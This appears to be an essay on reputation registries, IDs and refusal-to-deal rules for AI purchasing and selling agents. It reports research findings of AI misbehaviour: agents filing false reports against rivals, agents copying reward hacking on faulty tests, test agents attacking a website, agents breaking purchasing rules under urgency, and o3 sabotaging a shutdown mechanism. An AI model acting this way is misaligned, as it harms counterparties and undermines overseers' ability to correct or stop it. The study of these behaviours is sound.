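Customers can build a shared record of a seller only if they know they dealt with the same one. The pseudonyms proposed at the August workshop deliberately prevent this by giving each counterparty a different identifier for the seller. If the furniture maker knew the seller as 7F3 and the next buyer knew it as K92, a public warning about 7F3 would not help the next buyer.

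The registry could pool complaints. It can trace both 7F3 and K92 to the timber company, so it can record the furniture maker's complaint about 7F3 and tell anyone who asks about K92. This requires little work from buyers, but they have to trust the registry, which learns a good deal about who trades with whom.

Detailed answers about a seller's record can also link its separate IDs. If the registry reports 48 good outcomes and 2 bad ones, with the last complaint on 3 March, two buyers who compare answers can probably work out that 7F3 and K92 are the same company. Reporting only that fewer than 5% of deals led to complaints would be safer. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would pool records for agents that register on several blockchains. If the owner unlinked a registration from the agent's main identity, that identity would keep the penalties earned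 under the registration but lose the praise.

A second answer is for the agent to prove that it has a clean record without revealing who it is. It would use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. But the agent could leave out complaints against it. To prevent this, the seller could give the buyer a coded ticket in each deal, and victims could put their tickets on a public list. The seller would then have to prove that none of the listed tickets came from it. The issuer would still have to make sure that each principal has only one secret code for producing tickets, because a cheat could otherwise use a second code with no complaints linked to it. Ethereum's *ERC-8126* proposes zero-knowledge proofs for checking an agent's security, but not its history of complaints.

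The third answer is for agents to use a public, lasting ID when the stakes are high. The timber company's agent could use pseudonyms for price enquiries and small orders, but show its public ID whenever it asks for a deposit of more than $1,000. This works with ordinary digital signatures. As with Friedman and Resnick's lifetime identifier, agents that declined to use the public ID would count as newcomers. However, rivals might be able to see how many large orders the company gets, and fraudsters would keep their deposit requests just below the threshold.

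For firms that sell goods, the third answer is probably best for now, because they usually trade under a public name already. A person whose agent buys medicine has much more to lose from a public record, and because they pay in advance, the pharmacy has little need to know their history. Buyers could therefore keep their pseudonyms, while the registry privately tracks abuses such as repeated false complaints.

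### False complaints and retaliation

A false complaint hurts newcomers most. The reputation score of a seller with three good deals would drop from 0.80 to 0.67, while the score of a seller with 48 good deals and 2 bad ones would only drop from 0.94 to 0.92. A rival could file false complaints to keep new competitors out of the market.

The registry could accept complaints only from buyers who can show a signed agreement and a payment. A rival would then have to buy something before filing a false complaint, and if the registry weighted complaints by the size of the payment, a complaint about a one-dollar purchase would do little harm. Charging a fee to complain, refunded if the complaint succeeds, would also discourage false complaints, but it might deter victims who have just lost money.

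*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* suggests that raters could put down a deposit and lose it if a dispute showed their feedback was false. A participant in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread warns that a bond without a way to settle disputes gives too little security for most applications.

Sellers may also punish honest complaints by giving the buyer a bad rating in return. Buyers who expect this stay silent. The registry could withhold both ratings until both sides have submitted theirs or a deadline has passed, so that neither can react to the other's. It could also publish only totals, which fits the finding that raters are more candid in private. The seller would still need the details of a complaint to defend itself, and could usually tell who made it. The registry should therefore be suspicious of any later complaint by the seller about the same buyer.

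### Appeals and expiry

Under ERC-8004, anyone can reply to feedback, and raters can withdraw feedback they gave, though it remains visible. Nobody adjudicates disputes, so an honest seller who receives malicious feedback can only post a reply and hope that buyers read it.

A proper appeal needs someone independent who can hear both sides and correct the record. The registry also has to decide what buyers see while a complaint is under review. If complaints count immediately, a rival can ruin a seller's busiest month with an invented one, but if they count only once upheld, a cheat can keep collecting deposits for weeks. As a compromise, the registry could leave the score unchanged, show that a complaint is pending, and temporarily lower the limit on the deposits the seller can collect.

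Some appeals would be easy to settle. If the haulage firm signed for the delivery, software can check the signature. A dispute over whether the oak was dry enough probably needs a person, whose time could cost more than the deposit.

A correction also has to reach everyone who has seen the complaint. Xu proposes "negative credentials", signed statements that an agent has misbehaved, which would let a warning travel from one marketplace to another. But copies might stay in circulation after a successful appeal, so buyers should check whether a negative credential is still valid, as they would with any other credential.

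The more often fraud is exposed, the sooner a bad record can expire and still deter cheating. In the earlier example, a seller who cheated gained 2 at once and lost 2 in every later round once exposed. Suppose instead that the record expires after a while and buyers then trust the seller again. A three-round record deters a patient seller (δ = 0.9) if half of all frauds are exposed. The record must last six rounds if a quarter are exposed, and it must never expire if only one in nine is.

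A record can also become outdated when the agent changes. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose signed records of how reliably an agent works within set limits. Each record is valid for a fixed period but can become void earlier if the agent's model, tools or permissions change. This makes sense for evidence of competence, because a new model may perform quite differently. Complaints shouldn't lapse so easily, or a trivial update would clear a cheat's record. A complaint about late deliveries caused by faulty software could expire once the company had replaced the software. If the company itself decided to keep the deposit, the complaint should stay on its record for the full period, whichever agent it uses next.

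## Enforcing norms by refusing to deal

The Cooperative AI Foundation's proposal depends on agents being willing to refuse a deal. A purchasing agent can also take less drastic steps, such as asking for a bond or placing a smaller order.

### Four rules for a purchasing agent

The simplest rule is to refuse every agent without an ID. In the earlier example of a market with 1,000 timber sellers, 40 of the 340 unregistered sellers were frauds, against 10 of the 660 registered ones. On a $2,000 deposit, the furniture maker would lose about $235 on average with an unregistered seller and about $30 with a registered one. The purchasing agent should therefore refuse an unregistered seller that is only $100 cheaper, but if the seller is $500 cheaper, the furniture maker does better on average by taking the risk.

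The purchasing agent could instead refuse any seller whose reputation score is too low. With a threshold of 0.9 on the beta reputation score, it would accept the seller with 48 good deals and 2 bad ones, but turn away every seller with fewer than eight good deals, including the honest sawmill that opened last week. If every buyer used this threshold, the sawmill would never get its first order.

A third rule is to deal with anyone who puts up a bond. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a simulated market in which the AI model GPT-4o plays both buyers and sellers. Its payoffs show how large a bond has to be. A seller earns $4 by selling a high-quality product honestly and $6 by passing off a low-quality one as high-quality. Sellers who claim high quality put up an $8 bond, and a buyer can pay $1 to challenge the claim. A seller who loses the challenge forfeits the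 bond and loses $2 overall. If buyers successfully challenge a share p of the fakes, faking earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, so honesty pays better only if buyers catch more than a quarter of them.

Finally, the purchasing agent can risk less by starting with a small order, such as $1,000 worth of oak with a $200 deposit, and placing full-sized orders once the seller has delivered. In the earlier calculation, a 1 in 9 chance of exposure was enough to keep the seller honest. Cheating on a first order a tenth of the size gains only a tenth as much and still puts the later orders at risk, so a chance of about 1 in 90 is enough. But the furniture maker has to wait longer for its oak and pay for an extra delivery, and the seller could still cheat on a later, larger order.

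Unlike the threshold, the last two rules let an honest newcomer start trading. A sensible purchasing agent would probably combine all four, for example by buying samples from anyone but asking for an ID, a good score or a bond as the deposit grows.

### Who pays for refusing

A purchasing agent that follows these rules is only protecting its principal's money, but enforcing a norm for everyone's benefit can require a sacrifice. Suppose the oak seller always delivers, but its agent keeps crashing websites while looking for customers. The furniture maker can save $500 without risk by buying from this seller. If it refuses, it gives up that saving and the seller loses one customer, but the benefit goes to website owners the furniture maker has never met.

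Suppose the seller gains $10,000 from flooding websites with requests and earns $200 on each order. At least 50 buyers would have to refuse to order before the flooding stopped being profitable, and together they would give up $25,000. If the seller believed they would refuse, it wouldn't flood the websites, and nobody would have to give up anything. But the buyers face a free-rider problem. Each would rather let the others refuse, so the threat isn't very believable.

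Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, describe "second-order free riders", who cooperate with everybody, whatever the other party has done. If the whole population does this, cheats go unpunished and can return.

In *Friends No More*, Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer simulated a population of 100 simple software agents. Some honest agents, the enforcers, blocked agents that they knew had cheated. Other honest agents, called "meek", dealt with everyone and blocked nobody. As the share of enforcers grew, violations fell, and the blocking also protected the meek agents. However, blocking did not disadvantage the enforcers in this simulation, and *Friends No More* notes that other studies found enforcement less effective when it did. The network was also fixed, so a blocked cheat could not rejoin under a new identity.

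Under the law merchant's rule, only traders who had made a query could complain. This gives buyers a reason to check a record, but no reason to turn down a safe bargain once they have checked it.

Another approach is to pay agents for enforcement. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) describes a scheme for a website where agents check one another's posts before they appear. An agent pays one token to post. If a share b of posts break the rules by accident, an agent that finds one earns 1/b tokens. When b is 5%, the reward is 20 tokens, so checkers earn one token per check on average. The scheme doesn't fine violators because many open systems can't prevent whitewashing. IDs that are hard to replace would make fines more practical.

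They also proved that their scheme can't eliminate deliberate violations, although it can make them as rare as its designers like. If nobody ever broke the rules, checkers would earn nothing and would stop checking, and people would then gain by breaking the rules. A timber market could offer similar rewards for proof of fraud. Rewarding buyers for refusing a bargain would be much harder, because anyone could claim to have been tempted.

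### When refusing is justified

Refusing to deal with a cheat can damage the refuser's reputation. If a registry scored agents by the share of proposed deals they completed, a furniture maker that turned away five known cheats would look unreliable. Other agents might then refuse to deal with it, and their scores would fall too.

In the theory of indirect reciprocity, a score like this is called image scoring. Helping someone raises the score and refusing to help lowers it, no matter who the other party is. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2016) describes a bad image under this rule as contagious. Agents that punish cheats by refusing to help them harm their own reputations, but if they help, cheating has no consequences. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* calls this problem the rule's Achilles heel.

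An alternative rule, called standing, takes the other party's record into account. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* explains that everyone starts in good standing and loses it if they fail to help someone else in good standing. Refusing to help someone in bad standing does not harm the refuser's own standing. According to *A tale of two defectors*, cooperation based on standing remains stable when participants sometimes make mistakes, whereas cooperation based on image scoring fails.

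*Tit for Tattling* (2022) describes a stricter version called stern judging, which also takes away the good standing of anyone who helps a cheat. The table shows how each rule would treat a buyer. The last column shows the rule studied in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, under which the buyer is not judged when the other party has a bad record.

| What the buyer does | Image scoring | Standing | Stern judging | Conditional assessment |
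|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with a good seller | Better | Good | Good | Better |
| Refuses a good seller | Worse | Bad | Bad | Worse |
| Refuses a bad seller | Worse | No harm | Good | No change |
| Deals with a bad seller | Better | No harm | Bad | No change |

Standing requires more information than image scoring. To judge whether the furniture maker was right to refuse the oak seller, others need to know the seller's standing, which depends on how the seller treated its earlier partners and on those partners' own standing. In *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) doubt that many societies have this much information. They studied a simpler record that counts only how often someone has defected, even against cheats. The record turns bad once the count reaches a limit.

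For this to work, an agent one step from the limit must still be willing to punish a cheat and take the extra mark. It will do so only if it would lose a lot by cooperating with the cheat. Clark and colleagues express the condition as g < l/(1 + l), where g is the extra gain from cheating an honest partner and l is the loss from being honest with a cheat, both divided by the gain from mutual honesty. In the oak example, cheating gains an extra 2 and mutual honesty gains 2, so g = 1. Since l/(1 + l) is always less than 1, this simple record would fail however much a victim lost.

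A central registry makes standing much easier to use, because it can look up the seller's status at the moment the buyer refused to deal. The registry should judge the buyer by the status it was showing then, so the refusal is still justified if the seller wins an appeal a week later.

The theory also treats refusing to help and cheating as the same act, but they differ in a market. A furniture maker can decline a known cheat's offer of oak without doing anything wrong, but if it accepts the oak and then withholds payment because the seller once cheated somebody else, it has broken its own agreement. The registry could therefore ignore declined offers and count every broken agreement against whoever broke it. Ignoring refusals also fits how people tend to judge them. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020) found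 in experiments that people rated a justified refusal as neither good nor bad.

This protects a buyer that refuses to deal with a cheat, but doesn't compensate it for the lost $500. Under stern judging, a buyer that deals with a known cheat risks losing its own partners, which gives it a reason to refuse. But one false complaint against a popular seller could then put hundreds of its customers in bad standing.

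### A legal duty to check

Hadfield's off-switch depends on a legal duty for buyers to check that an agent is still registered. That duty would also give buyers their own reason to refuse deals with unregistered agents.

If inspectors catch one violation in a hundred, the fine has to exceed $50,000 to outweigh a saving of $500. A fine that large could bankrupt a small furniture maker. If signed transaction logs let inspectors catch one in ten, a fine of just over $5,000 is enough.

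Hadfield compares this approach to the checks required of employers and banks. Employers face penalties if they don't check that a prospective employee is authorised to work, and banks face them if they don't check that a business opening an account or taking out a loan is properly registered. The state therefore doesn't have to find every unauthorised worker or unregistered business itself. In a related proposal for registering advanced AI models, Hadfield and two colleagues would place the duty to check on commercial buyers, so foreign developers would also have to register to sell to them.

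An employer, however, may check a worker once and then employ them for years, while a purchasing agent might deal with a thousand strangers in a day. Software can handle this many checks, and Hadfield suggests that buyers of AI models might verify registration each time they use one. Businesses with purchasing agents would be harder to supervise than banks because there are far more of them, and a regulator can inspect a bank's files much more easily than those of every furniture maker.

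The duty would also enforce only the first of the four rules. Checking that someone may work doesn't tell an employer whether they are good at the job, and a registered seller might still deliver every order late. If the state revoked registrations for serious offences, buyers would have to refuse the worst agents but would still have to judge the rest themselves.

Penalties could also make buyers too cautious. If a furniture maker risks a fine for accepting an unregistered seller but nothing for refusing a registered one, its agent will refuse whenever the registry is slow to respond. The law could reduce this problem by protecting buyers that relied on a valid response from the registry, and by applying only to sales above a certain sum. A full revocation should require stronger evidence than a warning, because a mistaken revocation would cut an honest seller off from all its lawful business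 at once.

### Do AI agents shun cheats?

Vallinder and Hughes ran an early experiment on whether AI agents would enforce norms without a law. The agents played a donor game where, in each round, one agent could give some of its resources to another, which received twice the amount. Donors could see how the recipient had last behaved as a donor, how the recipient's partner in that round had behaved before that, and so on for up to three steps. Each population had 12 agents, and after 12 rounds the richer half survived and passed their strategies on to newcomers, for ten generations in total.

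Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose populations reliably learned to cooperate more over time, and they did so in only three of five runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved little, and GPT-4o got worse. By the tenth generation, one GPT-4o strategy was to give only 6% to a partner with no record. When donors could see only the recipient's last action, and not how its partners had behaved, cooperation increased less among Claude agents and disappeared among Gemini agents. This suggests that information about a recipient's past partners can matter in practice as well as in theory. These models are now old, so the differences between them are weak evidence about current agents. The experimenters also gave each agent a fixed name, which an ID system would have to provide outside the experiment.

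Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, gave agents more freedom to choose their partners. Their system, RepuNet, prompts each agent to rate the others, pass on gossip and decide whom to stay connected with. The researchers tested 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini in three settings and ran each setting five times. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by cheating, but both earn more if neither cheats than if both do. In the second, agents could join an energy-saving programme, and in the third they invested money with one another.

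| Cooperation in the last five rounds | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

In RepuNet, agents with good reputations formed clusters and isolated those that behaved badly. Its prisoner's dilemma used the same payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 as the oak example, and Clark and colleagues' simple record would fail with those payoffs. RepuNet's agents kept written assessments and could stop dealing with a bad partner, which probably helped.

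Gossip made little difference, perhaps because 20 agents can learn a lot about one another from experience. A market of strangers would depend much more on shared information. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving setting was positive, which suggests that a registry that relies on agents to complain may receive few complaints. Ren and colleagues also assigned the agents' names and ID numbers, so agents with bad reputations could not start again under new identities.

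*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested gossip where it should matter more, with a main game in which no two agents met twice. Without gossip, four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, never cooperated. When recipients could publicly praise or criticise donors, cooperation among these models rose to between 69% and 100%. The agents also became less willing to help an agent that always took and never gave. When two attackers praised each other and spread lies about everyone else, most of the eight models tested still did better than the attackers, because they compared the gossip with their own experience.

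Replacing written gossip with a 1 or 0 greatly reduced cooperation unless the agents had agreed on what the digits meant. Even then, several models did worse than with written messages. A registry that shows only "registered" or "revoked" should therefore explain what each label implies. In this study too, the population was fixed, and the attackers could not return under new names.

### Agents that report their rivals

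In these experiments, agents mainly decided for themselves whom to deal with. In the simulations in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, a platform could remove agents that others had reported. Agents competed in three settings: marketing on social media, answering chatbot requests and fishing in a shared lake. Each simulation lasted 15 rounds. Half the agents were good and half bad, and all ran on a version of the open model Qwen3. Some of the bad agents had only received extra training on bad advice and insecure code, with no instruction to abuse the reporting system.

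Under the simplest mechanism, a single report removed an agent for good. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the specially trained bad agents filed so many false reports that good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, their reports were mostly accurate, likely because a fishing agent benefits most from removing agents that take too many fish, while a marketer benefits from removing any competitor.

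The researchers then tried four sturdier mechanisms. The table shows how well each one separated these bad agents from good ones. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

| What happens after a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform removes the accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| A small AI model checks the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
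| The same, but a false report removes the reporter | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reports count according to the reporter's reliability | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| The same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing false reporters worked very well against agents explicitly instructed to abuse the system, but it also removed good agents that had made an honest mistake, which made the mechanism worse than chance in the chatbot setting. The last mechanism was the most consistent, ranking first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent.

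The platform gives each reporter a reliability score. Under the fourth mechanism, the score starts at 2/3 and becomes (2 + v)/(3 + v + f) after v accurate reports and f false ones. A reporter with ten of each therefore still scores 0.52. The fifth mechanism makes each false report count more than the last. If the first counts three times as much as an accurate report, the second six times, the third nine times and so on, the same reporter's score falls to 0.07 and the platform practically ignores its reports. A registry could weigh complaints against timber sellers in the same way.

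But this depends on reporters keeping their identities. A new agent's first report is enough to trigger a check, so a rival that can easily get new IDs could file each false report under a different one without losing influence. In the simulations, agents couldn't do this, and removed agents couldn't come back. The platform also carried out every removal, so the study shows how to handle complaints but not whether buyers would refuse a profitable deal.

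### When bad examples spread

Publicising misconduct may also encourage it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents solved programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% after seeing only honest work.

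Rejecting a cheat often failed to stop other agents from cheating. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw them cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, but that any visible cheat also shows them a method that works.

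Warnings were more effective. In networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. After three further rounds, 30% of agents were cheating if the honest agents stayed silent, but 12% if the honest agents warned the others about the faulty test. Results also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

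Vaid fixed the teams and networks in advance, so an agent didn't lose future partners when its cheat was rejected. The experiments therefore don't show that exclusion would fail. They do suggest that a registry should be careful about what it publishes. It can safely warn buyers that a seller kept a deposit, since nobody needs instructions to do that. But if a seller's agent found a way to fake delivery receipts, the registry should describe the method only to those who can fix the weakness.

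### Agents that never ask to trade

Refusing to deal affects only agents that want something from someone who checks. In the earlier repeated game, a cheat still earns more than an honest seller if fewer than about 56% of buyers look up the seller. Cheats can also deal with one another, as violators did in Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues' simulation once nearly everyone else had blocked them.

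Refusing to deal doesn't stop intruders, because they don't ask for permission. When OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face, there was no deal for Hugging Face to refuse. IDs might have helped investigators trace the attack faster if the agents' traffic had carried them. Faster tracing helps a victim find out whom to call and whom to hold responsible, and it may shorten an attack that is still under way. But it doesn't fix the weakness that lets an intruder in. That takes better security at the target and better control by the company that runs the agents.

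A boycott afterwards would hardly have affected the test agents either, because they had no customers to lose. OpenAI does have customers, so a sanction would have to fall on the company. IDs can help prevent an intrusion if the intruder first has to rent computers or open a bank account, since the provider could refuse, but not if the agent already has everything it needs.

### Shutting out the wrong agents

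Agents may also refuse too many others. Even without a registry, they tend to stick with partners they know. In *Diagon* (2026), a simulated labour market where AI agents hire one another, agents formed repeat partnerships far more often than chance would predict. This makes it hard for newcomers to find work even before anyone adds a strict rule about reputation scores. Agents that paid reliably also tended to end up richer, although this is only a correlation.

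Mistakes do more harm when everyone relies on the same record. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sellers are frauds, and a registry flags 90% of the frauds but also 5% of the honest sellers. It would flag 45 frauds and about 48 honest sellers. An honest seller loses one customer if a single buyer wrongly distrusts it, but may have to close if all buyers follow the registry. Buyers therefore have good reason to respond to weak evidence by requiring a bond or placing a smaller order, and to refuse to deal only when someone has examined the case.

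Established sellers could also exclude a rival on purpose. Zhu and colleagues warn that people could use reputation systems to ostracise others unfairly. Ten timber firms might file complaints about a new competitor, each based on a real purchase and a trivial defect. Checking whether the complaints were true wouldn't stop the firms, because every complaint would pass. The registry would have to notice that the complaints came from competitors and judge whether the defects mattered.

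Finally, the norm itself can be bad. Suppose the ten firms agree on a minimum price and refuse to work with any haulage company that carries a discounter's timber. Haulage companies with no quarrel with the discounter would then have to join the boycott to keep their other customers. Stern judging works in this way, and lasting IDs would make it easier to spot anyone who didn't comply. Vallinder and Hughes raise a similar concern that agents that learn to cooperate could collude on behalf of different firms to manipulate prices. A registry can refuse to record price-cutting as an offence, but it can't stop the firms from keeping their own list, so competition authorities would still have to look for such agreements.

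## Whether reputation can discipline an AI agent

If every timber buyer looks up sellers and acts on what it finds, this can protect buyers in two ways. Screening uses a seller's past to predict how the next deal will go, so buyers can avoid the worst sellers. Deterrence changes what sellers do, because they expect to lose business if they have a bad record.

Screening and deterrence can each work without the other. Drivers avoid a car model with a history of brake failures, even though a car can't change its behaviour to protect its reputation. A trader new to a town has no record to screen, but may deal honestly to build one. So reputation can still be used to screen AI agents even if they don't fear a bad one, and it may still deter them even if their past behaviour doesn't predict their future behaviour.

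### The case against reputation

Hu and colleagues argue that reputation can do neither job for agents built on language models. They call these agents "dissociative", after dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory. In their analogy, a credit score would attach to that person's name, but a very different personality might be using the name from one deal to the next.

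The argument starts from eight conditions that they think reputation needs:

1. The party with the reputation persists over time.
2. Its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour.
3. The same parties deal with each other repeatedly.
4. Both that party and the community remember what happened.
5. Others can observe its behaviour or get reliable reports of it.
6. It experiences a bad reputation as a cost.
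7. A new identity is expensive.
8. Others see it punished and learn from this.

In their account, people meet these conditions because each has a single body that lasts, can suffer and is hard to copy. They then describe four features of AI agents that break the conditions:

- Interchangeable parts: an operator can replace an agent's model, instructions, tools or memory without changing its name.
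- A changeable character: a new prompt can make the same model behave quite differently, and its character can also drift during a long conversation.
- Detachable memory: an agent's dealings don't alter the model's weights, and its operator can wipe or edit whatever memory it keeps elsewhere.
- Easy replacement: an operator can delete an agent and start an identical one at almost no cost.

An agent's parts can be swapped and the whole agent is easily replaced, so buyers can't be sure which agent a record describes. Its character can also change, which makes the record a poor guide to the next deal. Punishment teaches the agent nothing lasting because its memory can be removed. Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail", in which an operator tells an agent that it has been punished. The agent may write a convincing apology, but the lesson is lost when the operator resets the conversation.

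They conclude that agents need rules and monitoring in advance instead of a reputation afterwards. Operators would tie each ID to a particular configuration, and software would monitor the agent and restrict or stop it as soon as it departed from its declared behaviour.

Central IDs most directly address the ease of replacing an identity, but Hu and colleagues overstate this problem. They cite Cheng and Friedman's proof as showing that no reputation system for agents can resist fake identities, but the proof covers only systems that treat all participants symmetrically. Friedman and Resnick found that free name changes reduce a community's earnings without causing cooperation to collapse. Hu and colleagues concede that large deposits could make fake identities unprofitable. They object that deposits rely on economic regulation instead of reputation, but an issuer could combine the two.

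### Swapping the model behind a good record

Limiting the number of IDs doesn't stop a company from replacing parts of an agent while keeping its ID. Suppose the timber company's sales agent has 48 good outcomes and 2 bad ones, which gives it a score of 0.94. To save money, the company moves the agent to a cheaper model that often sells oak the company doesn't have, and buyers lose their deposits in 30% of deals. The switch leaves the agent's score at 0.94 because its ID and keys stay the same.

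The next buyer therefore still expects to lose about $115 of a $2,000 deposit, when the true average loss is $600. The score takes about eleven more deals to fall to 0.9, and by then around three buyers have lost their money.

Hu and colleagues call this "config-swap laundering". It can be unintentional, because a cloud provider may update a model without telling the companies that use it. ERC-8004 offers no protection, since it ties an agent's identity to a blockchain address, not the software behind it.

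Changing an agent's model can change its behaviour a great deal, even if its instructions stay the same. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental rule called for certified suppliers on large purchases, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. Across the same set of rule wordings and fines, the least compliant model chose a certified supplier 43.5% of the time and the most compliant one 89.5%. Neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted how compliant a model would be, so someone relying on an agent's old record couldn't correct it by looking up the new model's benchmark scores.

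The same model can also behave differently under pressure. In one condition, the instructions mentioned the rule without telling the agent to follow it, and described a small fine as unlikely. When the employee said the order was urgent, no model complied more than 9% of the time. An agent's record on non-urgent orders would have been a poor guide to how it handled these urgent ones.

This is good evidence that an agent's record can mislead buyers. Hu and colleagues go further and call such records systematically misleading, not just noisy. That is true if the seller swaps the model or behaves badly only on large orders. But if a company keeps the same configuration and sells similar oak in similar circumstances, a buyer should be able to learn something about the next deal from the past fifty.

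### Tying the ID to the configuration

Buyers could allow for a swap if they knew about it. Configuration binding would tell them, roughly as follows:

1. An auditor or issuer approves the agent's model, instructions and tools, and computes a hash of each.
2. The issuer puts these hashes in the agent's credential.
3. Before a deal, secure hardware on the agent's computer hashes what is actually running and signs the result.
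4. The purchasing agent compares the two sets of hashes. If they differ, it refuses the deal or treats the seller as changed.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) tested a similar check against three attacks. The check raised the share of attacks stopped from 0% to 100% when the attacker quietly replaced the model, from 81% to 100% for poisoned tools, and from 27% to 100% for replaced instructions. The computation is also fast. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), hashing a set of 100 tools took about 52 millionths of a second.

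A seller wouldn't want to show buyers its instructions, which might include the lowest price it will accept. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the configuration matches the approved one without revealing its contents.

But matching hashes don't show that the approved configuration is safe. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes a "composition problem", in which individually harmless tools become dangerous together. For example, an agent could leak customer files by reading them with one tool and emailing them with another, even if an auditor had approved both tools.

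The check also requires access to the computer that runs the model, which a cloud provider may not give. An outsider can instead send the agent the same tasks from time to time and look for changes in how it responds. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) describes this approach for coding agents and treats the result as evidence about the model, not proof. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* found that models with a deliberately hidden flaw gave noticeably different answers even to ordinary prompts. Changes can also have innocent causes. In an example from Ramil and colleagues, an agent that should respond within 200 milliseconds takes 220, which could mean a different model or a busy server.

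### When every update resets the record

Hu and colleagues want any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory to trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. They acknowledge a "granularity problem" in deciding how large a change must be to count.

An agent that remembers its customers changes its memory in every deal. If each change counted as a new configuration, the agent would always be a newcomer. Even weekly resets would be too frequent for a seller with five deals a week, because five good deals raise its score only to 0.86. But if buyers ignored changes to the instructions, the company could keep the approved model and tell it to take deposits for oak that doesn't exist.

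Buyers could instead keep the old deals in the score but count them for less after an update. The table applies this to the timber company's record of 48 good deals and 2 bad ones.

| Weight on deals before the update | Score right after the update | After 10 more deals, 3 of them bad | After 10 more good deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
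| 0% (full reset) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

With a weight of 10%, the bad model's score drops fairly quickly, while a seller whose update did no harm is back above 0.9 after ten deals. The weight could stay at 100% after a spelling correction in the instructions and fall to 10% after a change of model. Somebody would have to classify the changes, and sellers would try to pass off large ones as small. As with expiry, complaints about the company's own decisions should keep their full weight.

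### When the principal has something to lose

The timber company's managers chose the cheaper model, and the company loses orders when the score falls. Its reputation is worth about $18,000 in future profits, so it has good reason to test a new model before using it. Deterrence can therefore work even if the agent has no memory or fear, as long as the principal can control the agent's behaviour.

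Reputation can discipline firms even though they have no bodies. Hu and colleagues answer that this works because shareholders lose money, executives may face prosecution and employees lose their jobs. But most AI agents today also have people behind them who can suffer similar losses. Hu and colleagues accept that sanctions can reach an identifiable operator, but they argue that this will become less common.

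In a long chain of delegation, the person who gets the blame may have had little control over what happened. Hu and colleagues use Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for this, because the person absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Suppose the timber company hires a haulage firm, whose agent hires a warehouse's agent, which hires a small agent that loses the oak. The timber company's managers could be blamed for the loss without ever having heard of the last agent.

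If each party complains about the one it hired, the damage to reputation can pass down the chain. But if each firm works out who was at fault only 80% of the time, a complaint that three firms must pass on reaches the end of the chain about half the time, so deterrence weakens with each link but doesn't vanish. A firm that can't pass the complaint on is left with the bad mark, which gives it a reason to keep better logs.

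Reputation is harder to use against an agent without a principal, because no person loses anything when the agent gets a bad record. The agent's owner may have abandoned it while it was still running, or another agent may have created it. Hu and colleagues also point to agents on blockchains that control their own money and pay for their own operation.

An issuer could refuse IDs to such agents, and buyers could refuse to deal with them. If these agents need income from customers to pay for computing power, those that cheat will eventually run out of money. This removes bad agents but doesn't deter them, because deterrence requires an agent to care about what happens next. An agent that starts with a lot of money could also do harm for a long time before it runs out.

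### Fear of a penalty the agent has never suffered

Arbel and colleagues argue that an agent can respond to a penalty without feeling anything or having suffered one before. An agent that plans a poetry reading already works around the venue's price and closing time. A competent agent will also take a penalty into account if it knows the penalty would interfere with its goal.

An AI agent may respond to the threat of a penalty by trying to avoid the penalty instead of behaving better. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told that they would never run again. They can't have learned this from being deleted before, so they were responding to a consequence they expected.

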